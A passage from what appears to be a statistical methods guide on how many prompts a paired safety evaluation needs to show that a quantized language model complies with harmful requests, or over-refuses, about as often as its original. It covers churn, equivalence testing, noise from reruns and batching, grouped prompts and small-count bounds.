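| 5 points | 310 | 340 | 250 |

All of these are proportional to churn, so 20% churn doubles them. Halving the margin quadruples them.

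More disagreement makes a shift harder to detect because, as Kübler and colleagues explain, the size of the shift is only part of the signal. At 4% churn, a 2-point rise means that 3% of prompts moved toward compliance and 1% moved away, a ratio of three to one. At 20% churn, it means that 11% moved toward compliance and 9% moved away, which is much closer to an even split. Calculating how many prompts are needed to detect a 2-point shift therefore requires an estimate of churn.

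An example from a different field suggests that the detection formula is accurate even for fairly small evaluations. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers add-ons meant to make AI agents more reliable, each tested on 60 tasks. An add-on that improved 5% of the tasks and harmed none would have had a 7.9% chance of a significant result, and detecting the improvement with 80% power would have required 157 tasks. Churn and shift are both 5% in this example, and the formula gives the same number of tasks, 7.85 × 0.05/0.05² = 157.

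If the original model complies with 1% of requests, the 25% relative limit proposed earlier gives a margin of 0.25 percentage points. Even if churn is only 1%, showing non-inferiority requires 6.18 × 0.01/0.0025², or about 9,900 prompts.

Julious treats 80% power as the minimum and 90% as the standard for important trials, because dropping from 90% to 80% doubles the chance of a miss and saves only a quarter of the sample. For equivalence, raising power from 80% to 90% increases the constant in the sample size formula from 8.56 to 10.82. With 10% churn and a 5-point margin, that means 430 prompts instead of 340. The extra prompts add little expense if the model replies are cheap to generate.

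### When the true shift is not zero

The equivalence and non-inferiority formulas assume that quantization has done nothing at all to the rate. That is optimistic. A build might really be 1 point worse, well within a 5-point margin, and the evaluators would still want to establish that it is within the margin. Minitab's *Power for equivalence tests* notes that power is greatest when the true difference is near the center of the limits. Away from the center, the normal approximation gives

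power = Φ((m − d)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + d)/SE − 1.645) − 1

where SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. There's no simple way to solve this for n, so the evaluators try increasing values until the power reaches 80%. With 10% churn and a margin of 5 points, they would find the following:

| Size of the true shift | Equivalence | Non-inferiority, if compliance rose | Non-inferiority, if compliance fell |
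|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 340 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 point | 400 | 390 | 170 |
| 2 points | 690 | 690 | 130 |
| 3 points | 1,550 | 1,550 | 100 |
| 4 points | 6,180 | 6,180 | 80 |

A true shift of 2 points, rather than zero, doubles the number of prompts needed to establish equivalence. An evaluator who planned for zero shift and ran 340 prompts would then have only about a 54% chance of establishing it. If the shift is as large as the margin, no number of prompts is enough, which is correct because such a build should not pass as equivalent.

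When the true shift exceeds about a third of the margin, the test almost never fails at the far limit, so the required number of prompts is close to 6.18 × p_d/(m − |d|)². This is the non-inferiority formula with the margin replaced by the distance from the true shift to the nearer limit.

The last column shows that a non-inferiority test needs fewer prompts when a build has become more cautious. Flight and Julious give a comparable example for a pain treatment. If the treatments are truly equal, a non-inferiority trial needs 338 patients per group. It needs 235 if the new treatment is better by a fifth of the margin, and 527 if it is worse by the same amount. But planning a safety evaluation around an expected improvement is risky, because the evaluation will be too small if the improvement doesn't appear.

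A sensible plan assumes the largest shift that the evaluators think plausible and would still accept. If a build is likely to be 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, a plan that assumes no shift will use far too few prompts. With 10% churn, the evaluation needs about 6,180 prompts, almost three times the 2,140 in the earlier table.

### Singh's formula gives 60% power

Singh has published what seems to be the most directly relevant set of sample sizes, a table of how many items an evaluation needs in order to establish that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. It relies on churn rates taken from public evaluation records of accuracy (the next section looks at where such estimates come from), and none of the numbers comes from a safety test. Singh's formula is

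n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p_d/m² = 6.18 × p_d/m²

He presents this as the number of items an equivalence test needs for 80% power when the true difference is zero, but it is the number a non-inferiority test needs. With that many items, the observed difference has a 20% chance of being too high and a 20% chance of being too low. Both can't happen at once, so the equivalence test succeeds only 60% of the time.

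The mistake is easy to make. Singh correctly explains in an appendix why each test uses the one-sided value 1.645, but then uses a formula that allows each test the full 20% chance of failure. For both paired designs and separate groups, Julious divides that chance between the two tests when the true difference is zero, which changes 0.84 to 1.28. Flight and Julious give the two formulas in the same guide. For their pain treatment, they calculate 338 patients per group for non-inferiority and 417 for equivalence with the same limit, both at 90% power and the 2.5% level.

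Replacing 6.18 with 8.56 raises every number in Singh's table by 39%. For a margin of 2 points and the median churn in each benchmark family, the results are:

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items according to Singh | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
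| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

For MMLU, the correction raises the requirement from 8,656 items to about 12,000 for a 1-point margin, and from 962 to about 1,330 for a 3-point margin. Singh advises cautious planners to use the 75th percentile of churn instead of the median. On MMLU the 75th percentile is 25.9%, which makes the corrected requirement about 5,500 items for a 2-point margin.

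Establishing equivalence takes about 9% more items than detecting a difference at the same margin, since the correct constants are 8.56 for equivalence and 7.85 for detection. Singh also remarks that detection takes more items, which would be true if his constant for equivalence, 6.18, were right. Equivalence still takes more items if the evaluators use the stricter 2.5% level for each equivalence test, or if they use a one-sided difference test.

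The correction doesn't affect his broader points. His paired and unpaired columns contain the same constant, so pairing still reduces the number of prompts by the same factor (3.6 on MMLU), and the ranking of the benchmarks doesn't change. The lower power also doesn't make anyone more likely to declare equivalence wrongly. However, people who plan from the table would fail to establish equivalence in two in five evaluations of a truly unchanged model, when they had expected to fail in one in five.

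### What common safety test sets can resolve

Evaluators rarely write thousands of new prompts. They take an existing test set, so for them the useful calculation runs backwards, from the number of prompts to the shift or margin that it can support:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(p_d/n)

smallest certifiable margin = 2.93 × √(p_d/n)

The second quantity, the smallest certifiable margin, is the narrowest margin within which the evaluation would have 80% power to establish equivalence if the true shift were zero. The table gives both quantities for the safe prompts in XSTest, the harmful instructions in AdvBench, and two other public sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. Each cell shows the minimum detectable effect followed by the smallest certifiable margin, in percentage points.

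| Test set | Prompts | 5% churn | 10% churn | 20% churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 5.6 / 5.9 | 7.9 / 8.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 5.0 / 5.2 | 7.1 / 7.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 3.0 / 3.1 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 6.0 / 6.2 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 3.9 / 4.1 | 5.5 / 5.7 |

None of these sets can support a 2-point margin, even at 5% churn. Churn would have to be 2.1% or less for SORRY-Bench to support it, and 1.2% or less for the safe prompts in XSTest. At 10% churn, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench can support a 5-point margin, but StrongREJECT and XSTest cannot. Testing only for non-inferiority rather than equivalence narrows the smallest margin each set can support by 15%, which is just enough to bring StrongREJECT and XSTest within 5 points.

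These figures are best cases because they assume a true shift of zero and, for the minimum detectable effect, a test that performs as well as the normal approximation. They also treat every reply as either complying or refusing. If a judge gives partial scores instead, evaluators have to measure the variance of the difference between the two builds' scores and use it in place of p_d.

Combining StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench gives 1,273 prompts, which at 10% churn lowers the smallest certifiable margin only to 2.6 points. Any requests that appear in more than one set reduce the gain. The pooled result can also hide opposite shifts, as Gringras's did.

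Capability evaluations use many more questions. In one comparison by Kübler and colleagues, a 70-billion-weight Llama model answered 20,282 questions with and without 8-bit storage of its working memory. Churn was 4.2%, and a drop in accuracy of only 0.29 points gave a one-sided p-value of 0.025. An evaluation with that size and churn could establish equivalence within about 0.4 points. Someone used to capability results could easily, but mistakenly, expect similar precision from a safety test with 313 prompts.

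### A shortcut that halves the sample

Many sample-size calculators handle only two separate samples. A user with paired data may therefore multiply the calculator's answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. Kotawala shows that this can give half the required number of prompts.

In Kotawala's example, one model is right on 65% of the items, the other on 60%, and the correlation is 0.30. Detecting the difference with a paired comparison requires 1,028 items, but the shortcut reduces 736 items per model to 515. With 515 items, the evaluation has only about a 51% chance of detecting the difference. The shortcut fails because the variance of a difference includes a contribution from each model, and the figure of 736 includes only one. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's sample size to the correct one approaches exactly one half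 as the two models become more alike, so the shortcut is worst for comparisons such as a quantized build against its original.

Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to a standard textbook formula and two popular programs, G*Power and the R package pwr, but this attribution is doubtful. An ordinary two-sample calculation for 65% against 60% gives 7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40)/0.05², or about 1,470 items per model. Comparing one model with a fixed, known rate takes half as many, so he may have used the tools' one-sample convention. He doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this mistake. His example can be used to check any calculator. Multiplying by 0.70 gives the right number if the calculator returns about 1,470 per model, but half the right number if it returns about 736.

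Calculating the sample size directly from churn, the share of prompts on which the models disagree, avoids the problem. In this example churn is about 33%, so the required sample is 7.85 × 0.33/0.05², or about 1,040 prompts. Subtracting the squared difference from the variance reduces this to 1,028.

### Leaving out prompts that rarely change

Prompts on which the builds agree cost as much to run as the others but add nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness in its choice of tokens and looked for questions that it always got right or always got wrong. There were 5,604 of these. Without them, the set was little more than half as long, but it still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 questions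 that flipped under 4-bit quantization. (They give the trimmed size as 6,807, although 12,032 minus 5,604 is 6,428.)

Suppose an evaluator removes 250 of the 500 prompts in the running example and keeps all 50 discordant ones. The shift doubles from 2 points to 4, and churn doubles from 10% to 20%. The ratio of the shift to its standard error stays the same, so a difference test has the same power with half the prompts.

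An equivalence test is different because its margin has a fixed meaning in percentage points. For the same build, the 90% interval was −0.3 to +4.3 on the full set, which is inside a 5-point margin, but −0.6 to +8.6 on the trimmed set, which is not. A 5-point margin on the trimmed set corresponds to only 2.5 points on the full set. To keep the original margin, evaluators have to multiply it by the ratio of the full set's size to the trimmed set's, which here raises it from 5 to 10 points. They should also state that the 10 points correspond to 5 on the full set, or readers will think the margin far too lenient. Trimming doesn't help establish a narrower margin on the full set, because it multiplies the shift and its uncertainty by the same factor.

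This conversion is exact only if the removed prompts never flip. In the MMLU-Pro trial, about one in seven flips occurred on the removed questions. Missing those flips matters little when the aim is to find evidence of damage somewhere. But in a safety evaluation, many of the most stable prompts will be requests that the original model refuses every time, and a quantized build that starts complying with them has lost an important safeguard. Dropping these prompts assumes that the build still refuses them, which is part of what an equivalence test is supposed to establish. A safer way to use fewer prompts is to keep all the unstable ones plus a random sample of the stable ones, and to weight the sample up to the stable prompts' original share when calculating the shift and its standard error.

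### Related prompts and joint claims

The formulas treat prompts as independent draws. Safety sets often break this assumption, for example by wrapping each harmful request in several jailbreak templates. If quantization makes a model comply with a request in one template, it may well do the same in another, so four versions of one request carry less information than four separate requests. Kotawala uses the standard correction, which multiplies the number of prompts by

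1 + (g − 1) × r

where g is the average number of prompts in a group and r is the correlation, within groups, of the −1, 0 or +1 scores. With 110 requests in four templates each and r = 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The 440 prompts are then worth about 275 independent ones, and at 10% churn the smallest certifiable margin grows from 4.4 points to 5.6.

Large groups can raise the required sample size even when the correlation within them is tiny. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro questions by subject, with about 859 in each group. For one pair of models the correlation was only 0.036, but the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621 because the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects. The effects of quantization could plausibly be concentrated in particular categories of harm in the same way.

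Evaluators need more prompts to claim that a build is equivalent on both harmful compliance and over-refusal, because both tests have to succeed. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, both will succeed only 64% of the time. For an 80% chance that both succeed, each needs about 89% power, which raises the constant for equivalence from 8.56 to 10.65.

Suppose the evaluators want a 3-point margin on both outcomes, expect 10% churn, and assume no true shift. The basic formula gives 950 prompts for each outcome. Allowing for the joint claim raises this to about 1,180 for each. If each harmful request is written in four templates, with the correlation above, the evaluation needs about 1,890 harmful prompts, roughly four times the size of SORRY-Bench.

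## Measuring churn and the other sources of noise

All the sample sizes above are proportional to churn, so evaluators who plan for 5% churn and find 15% will have run only a third of the prompts they needed. They can take a churn figure from published comparisons or measure it on their own two builds, and measuring is worth the effort because the published figures vary so much.

### Churn in public benchmark records

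Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median churn was 12%, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points, because answers that went from right to wrong were largely offset by answers that went from wrong to right. Singh credits *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta and colleagues, 2024) with showing that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while many individual answers flip. Dutta and colleagues proposed counting these flips as a separate measure.

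The two builds had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, the quantized build lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 questions, so a third of the results changed.

Some of Singh's records are of builds that hobbyists and other community members made from 2023-era models, and the rest are of newer builds from a single vendor.

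| | Community builds, 2023-era models | Vendor builds of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69% | 78% |

The newer builds changed about a third as many answers, yet a larger share of their comparisons were inconclusive. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and most of the evaluations were still too small to establish equivalence within 2 points. (The underlying counts also imply that 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different, which can happen when a precise evaluation finds a small difference.)

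These records are not a random sample of quantized models. The community comparisons cover only models for which someone submitted both versions to a public leaderboard, and the vendor evaluated its own builds. The records also cover only capability benchmarks. Churn on safety prompts depends on how often the models comply, so evaluators have to measure it separately.

### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run on the two builds the evaluators plan to compare. They draw prompts at random from the planned set, so that each template and harm category appears in roughly its planned share. They use the same judge, reply length and software as in the full evaluation, then count the discordant pairs.

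The resulting estimate is itself uncertain. Each pilot below finds churn of 10%, which on its own would suggest 340 prompts for equivalence within 5 points:

| Prompts in the pilot | Discordant pairs | 95% interval for churn | Prompts needed across that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 150 to 730 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 190 to 600 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 220 to 510 |

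With 340 prompts, there is roughly an even chance that true churn is higher than planned for and the evaluation is too small. A more cautious plan uses an upper limit on churn, calculated to exceed the true churn in about 80% of pilots. For a pilot with 10 discordant pairs in 100, this limit is 12.8%, which raises the number of prompts from 340 to about 440. Planning for the top of the 95% interval is safer but requires 600 prompts.

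A pilot on plain harmful requests may find no discordant pairs. With churn set to zero, every formula gives a sample size of zero, so only the upper confidence limit on churn is usable. If 100 prompts produce no discordant pairs, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, and establishing equivalence within 2 percentage points at that churn would take about 640 prompts.

Evaluators can keep the pilot prompts in the final analysis if a program tells them only how many pairs are discordant, not which way the labels changed. That number determines the sample size but gives almost no information about the shift, so nobody can stop early because the result looks good. If the churn estimate is wrong, the evaluation loses power but remains valid, because the final test uses the churn in the full data.

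### Why labels change when nothing relevant has changed

Some of the churn in a pilot comes from causes other than quantization, such as the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

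Programs that serve language models process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores for the candidate tokens depending on what other requests the server is handling. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), these differences matter only when the top candidates are nearly tied.

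*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a different batch size changed the next token, counting only up to the first difference in each reply. On mathematics and coding tasks, the token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the new token was almost always among the top few candidates, so a small gap between the top two suggests that the token may change. If every token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, about 17% of 64-token replies would contain a change. At 1.3%, about 57% would.

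Once one token changes, the rest of the reply can change too, because the model continues from different text. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts five times to each of four models with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

Most of these differences don't affect the label. Across Larsen's four models, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label in five runs. Churn compares only two runs, so it is lower. If one label in five differs from the rest, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, and if the labels split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Churn between two runs was therefore about half of Larsen's figures, or roughly 2.5% to 6%. Part of it came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Larsen also used three labels (refuse,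 partial and comply), which leaves more room for change than two.

The noise was much lower in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). Changing the batch altered 0.51% of safety labels on three small models, or an estimated 0.16% after removing the judge's mistakes. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

Kadadekar also tested whether the order of additions was the cause. On the same hardware, he reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed with the batch, including some capability questions. With the standard software, 22 labels changed, but none changed with a setting that makes each result independent of the batch.

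### Reruns and 8-bit builds as null comparisons

The noise can differ more than tenfold between set-ups, so evaluators need to measure it in their own. They can do this with a null comparison, which tests the original model against something that should behave the same. The simplest choice is a second run of the original.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified models four times each, with the prompts in shuffled order. They used 472 harmful requests in three forms, plain and inside each of two jailbreak templates, which gave 84 comparisons of a model with itself. The largest change in the compliance rate was 2.75 points, or 13 prompts, which is within their equivalence margin of 3 points.

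The table shows one rerun of five of these models, using a template that forbids the model to apologise or add disclaimers. The last column gives the smallest certifiable margin, calculated from the rerun's churn.

| Model | Became harmful | Became safe | Churn | Smallest certifiable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 17 | 19 | 7.6% | 3.7 points |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 14 | 10 | 5.1% | 3.0 points |
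| Qwen1.5-MoE | 9 | 11 | 4.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 | 4 | 3.4% | 2.5 points |
| Moonlight-16B | 3 | 5 | 1.7% | 1.8 points |

A net change of 2.75 points can be explained by chance, because the standard error at 7.6% churn is 1.3 points and the largest of 84 chance changes will often be more than twice that. But the change is close to the 3-point margin, which left little room for noise. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite's churn and 472 prompts, the unmodified model would have only about a 53% chance of passing an equivalence test against itself with that margin.

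A quantized build will usually flip at least as many labels as a rerun of the original does. If the original is unlikely to pass an equivalence test against its own rerun, evaluators need more prompts or several replies per prompt, rather than a wider margin, before they test the quantized build.

A rerun also helps to interpret the quantized build's churn. Suppose the build changes 50 of 500 labels, a rerun changes 20, and 12 prompts change in both. Then 38 prompts changed only under quantization and 8 only in the rerun. McNemar's test on 38 against 8 gives a p-value below 0.001, so the build changes more labels than noise alone would. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used this test for their own modified models. Excess churn shows that quantization affected individual replies, but those changes can cancel out and leave the compliance rate unchanged.

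The sample size calculation should use the build's total churn, without subtracting the rerun's churn, because the observed shift contains both kinds of noise.

The order of the prompts should change between runs. If the server receives the same prompts in the same batches, it may repeat the same rounding errors exactly, and the rerun will show no churn even though many prompts are close to a tie. The batch-independent setting has the same drawback. It makes results reproducible, but any small change to the weights can still change the results for prompts that are close to a tie.

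An 8-bit build changes the weights only slightly, so its churn shows how many labels flip when the model is slightly rounded. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used 8-bit builds as a null comparison for this reason. The method assumes that 8-bit rounding is harmless, which is itself an equivalence claim. Evaluators therefore have to compare both the 8-bit and 4-bit builds with the original, and they should also run the original twice.

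Null comparisons can also expose mistakes in the set-up. In a small study of one unmodified model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from each reply. Measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the outputs were identical. If the two builds in a safety evaluation accidentally run with different chat templates, judge instructions or other settings, the difference can easily look like an effect of quantization. Rerunning the original model through the quantized build's pipeline would catch many of these errors.

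### Several replies to each prompt

Many deployed models sample their replies, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and the temperature setting controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of Larsen's prompts received more than one label across five runs, which corresponds to churn of roughly 6% to 12% between two runs of the same model.

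Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. If each build answers every one of n prompts K times, then for 80% power

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from sampling a single reply from each build, averaged over the prompts, and ω² measures how much the difference between the two builds' long-run compliance rates varies from prompt to prompt. Sampling more replies per prompt shrinks the contribution of the first two terms but leaves ω² unchanged. With one reply per prompt and a small shift, the sum of the three terms is the churn.

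In Miller's example, an evaluation has 198 questions, σ² is 1/6 for each model, and ω² is 1/9. Using ten replies per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited replies would only lower it to about 6.6. (Miller says he assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, but an ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. With 0.5, the minimum detectable effect would fall from about 12.9 to 6.8 points.) His example spreads the questions evenly over all levels of difficulty. All of the variances would be smaller on a safety set where the model refuses most prompts every time.

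Reruns supply the numbers for a safety evaluation. Two sampled replies from the same build disagree with a probability of twice the variance of one reply, so the churn of a rerun equals 2σ². Suppose that churn between the two builds is 10% and that each build has churn of 6% against its own rerun. Each σ² is then 3%, which leaves 4% for ω². For equivalence within 5 points:

| Replies per prompt | Variance to use in place of churn | Prompts | Replies from each build |
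|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | 7% | 240 | 480 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 180 | 900 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 160 | 1,600 |

If new prompts are available, using them is more efficient than repeating old ones. Repetition is useful when the test set is fixed. In this example, five replies to each of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts would reduce the smallest certifiable margin from 5.2 points to 3.8.

The analyst has to average the replies to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating 313 prompts with five replies each as 1,565 separate observations would make the result look far more precise than it is.

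Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, because at temperature 1 a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five replies only 90.3% of the time. The extra replies are useful for learning how the model usually treats each prompt, but they aren't necessary for estimating the shift, since one sampled reply per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of the compliance rate. Taking a majority vote would bias that estimate, because a prompt that the model complies with in two of five attempts would count as a refusal.

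Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across questions, so it gets 67% right on average. At temperature 0, it would always give the answer it considers more likely and get 75% right. Greedy decoding can change a compliance rate in the same way, so a greedy evaluation doesn't establish equivalence for users who sample at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, averaging over repeated replies reduces only the noise from batching and from the judge.

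### Prompts that share a request or a topic

The correction for related prompts in the previous section requires a correlation that evaluators rarely know in advance. After a pilot, they can calculate the standard error directly from the groups. Each prompt has a score of +1, −1 or 0 as before. The analyst adds up the scores in each group, squares the totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. (Miller's exact version first subtracts the average score from each prompt's score, which makes little difference for small shifts.)

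Suppose that the 500 prompts in the running example are 100 requests in five templates each. There are still 30 changes toward compliance and 20 toward refusal, but they can fall in different patterns:

| Where the 50 discordant prompts fall | Sum of squares | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests, one template each | 50 | 1.4 points | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| 15 requests with two changes in the same direction, 20 with one | 80 | 1.8 points | −0.9 to +4.9 |
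| 10 requests, all five templates changing in the same direction | 250 | 3.2 points | −3.2 to +7.2 |

The correction factor, called the design effect, is 1.6 in the second row and 5 in the third, where the 500 prompts give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. The shift and the churn are the same in all three rows, so an analyst who ignored the grouping would report the first row's interval for all three.

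Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on capability tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring this gives a design effect of 9.3, so 1,000 questions carried about as much information as 110 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Both ratios are for the accuracy of a single model. The difference between two similar builds may vary less from group to group, but this has to be measured.

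Topics can matter as much as templates. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies, across several temperatures, received the same label. This was true of 89% of requests for copyrighted text, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A test set with many copyright requests will tend to have high churn, and a pilot that leaves them out will underestimate that churn.

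When a set has only a few templates, adding more requests cannot show how a model would respond under a new template. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer sub-networks in Qwen1.5-MoE left compliance with plain requests unchanged on net. The same modification raised compliance by 18.4 points under one jailbreak template and by 6.8 under another. If quantization has similarly uneven effects, an average over three templates describes only those three. Evaluators should report the shift for each template.

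### Different builds from the same method

A similar limit applies to builds, because two builds made with the same method and number of bits can still differ in their calibration data, the sample of text used to guide the rounding.

Singh tested how much the choice of calibration sample matters for GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods for making 4-bit builds. He drew five samples from the same collection of web text and gave each one to both methods. He repeated this for four models and scored every build on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the calibration sample.

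On GSM8K, the average accuracies of GPTQ and AWQ for Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.6 points. But accuracy spanned 4.8 points across the five GPTQ builds and 3.5 points across the five AWQ builds, so someone who made one build of each could easily have chosen the method with the lower average accuracy. On MMLU, the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across calibration samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions.

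Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 questions and churn between the methods was at least 17.7%. Some of those reversals might disappear with more questions. The MMLU results are stronger evidence that builds differ. All of these results concern accuracy, though, and the spread in refusal rates could be larger or smaller.

The consequence for planning is that **more prompts narrow a claim about one build, and only more builds support a claim about a quantization method**. Suppose the true shift varies between builds of one model with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (Singh's GPTQ builds spanned 1.6 to 6.4 points on MMLU, depending on the model, which corresponds to standard deviations of very roughly 0.7 to 2.7.) Even with unlimited prompts, the 90% interval for the method's average shift would typically extend this far on either side:

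| Builds tested | Reach of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |

The intervals for two and three builds are so wide because the analyst has to estimate the spread from the same few builds. They would be even wider with a limited number of prompts.

Individual builds can fall outside the margin even when the average shift is within it. If the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, about one build in 40 will be at least 3 points worse than the original. Five builds of one model support a claim only about that model, so a general claim about GPTQ or AWQ would need several models as well.

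A company that ships a single build can ignore this spread if it tests the exact file it ships. If it later repeats the quantization with new calibration data, it has to test again.

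## Checking that the evaluation could have seen a change

An evaluation can have enough prompts for its churn and a narrow interval around zero, yet still be poor evidence about safety. The prompts may be so easy to refuse that hardly any label could change, or the judge may miss much of the compliance that occurs, and the interval would not show either problem.

### Fewer than six discordant pairs

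The exact McNemar test gives its smallest two-sided p-value, 2 × 0.5^k, when all k discordant pairs move in the same direction. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so the test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs. An evaluator who runs 12 such tests and corrects for their number needs a p-value below 0.05/12, which takes at least nine discordant pairs.

Plain harmful requests can easily produce too few discordant pairs to detect a change. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 2 of 562 such requests and its 4-bit build with 3. The two builds differed on only one request, and with one discordant pair the p-value could only be 1.

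The small number of changed labels is still informative, because about 28 would have changed if the 4-bit build had become 5 points more compliant. When the original model almost never complies, nearly all changes are toward compliance, and a true rise of about 7.9/n, where n is the number of prompts, gives an 80% chance of six or more changes. For 520 prompts, that is a rise of 1.5 points, so a difference test on easy prompts can still detect a moderate rise.

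### The rule of three

Suppose that n prompts produce no discordant pairs. If the true churn were p_d, the probability of this would be (1 − p_d)^n, which falls to 5% when p_d is about 3/n. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that churn is below 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. Since the shift can't be larger than the churn, they can be at least as confident that the shift is within 3/n of zero.

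The same reasoning works when there are a few discordant pairs, with a larger number in place of 3. The table gives the upper limit on churn in percentage points, which is also an upper limit on the shift in either direction.

| Discordant pairs | 100 prompts | 313 prompts | 520 prompts | 953 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
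| 4 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

For Qwen3-4B, one of 562 pairs was discordant, which limits the shift to about 0.8 percentage points. This limit is small in absolute terms, but a rise of that size would more than triple a compliance rate of 0.4%.

When no label changes between the two builds, the usual confidence interval fails because its standard error is calculated from the observed churn. The standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that even 20 prompts can prove the builds never differ. A bootstrap interval, calculated by randomly resampling the prompts many times and measuring the shift each time, has the same defect because every resample gives a shift of zero.

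Score intervals avoid this. They test each candidate shift with the standard error that would apply if that candidate were the true shift. A true shift of d requires churn of at least d, so this standard error is at least √(d(1 − d)/n), which is above zero. Tango's interval, published in 1998, applies the idea to paired labels. With no discordant pairs, its 90% version extends on either side of zero to

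z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.645

or roughly 2.7/n. For 100 prompts that is 2.6 points, close to the 3.0 from the rule of three. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report Tango intervals alongside their exact McNemar tests.

### Four changed labels in 953

Speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing its weights. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, which the full model then accepts or rejects. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) compared three models with and without speculative decoding on 953 prompts. Under the looser of two acceptance rules, each model had between 2 and 4 discordant pairs, and the p-values were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. With so few discordant pairs, none of these tests could have rejected the null hypothesis.

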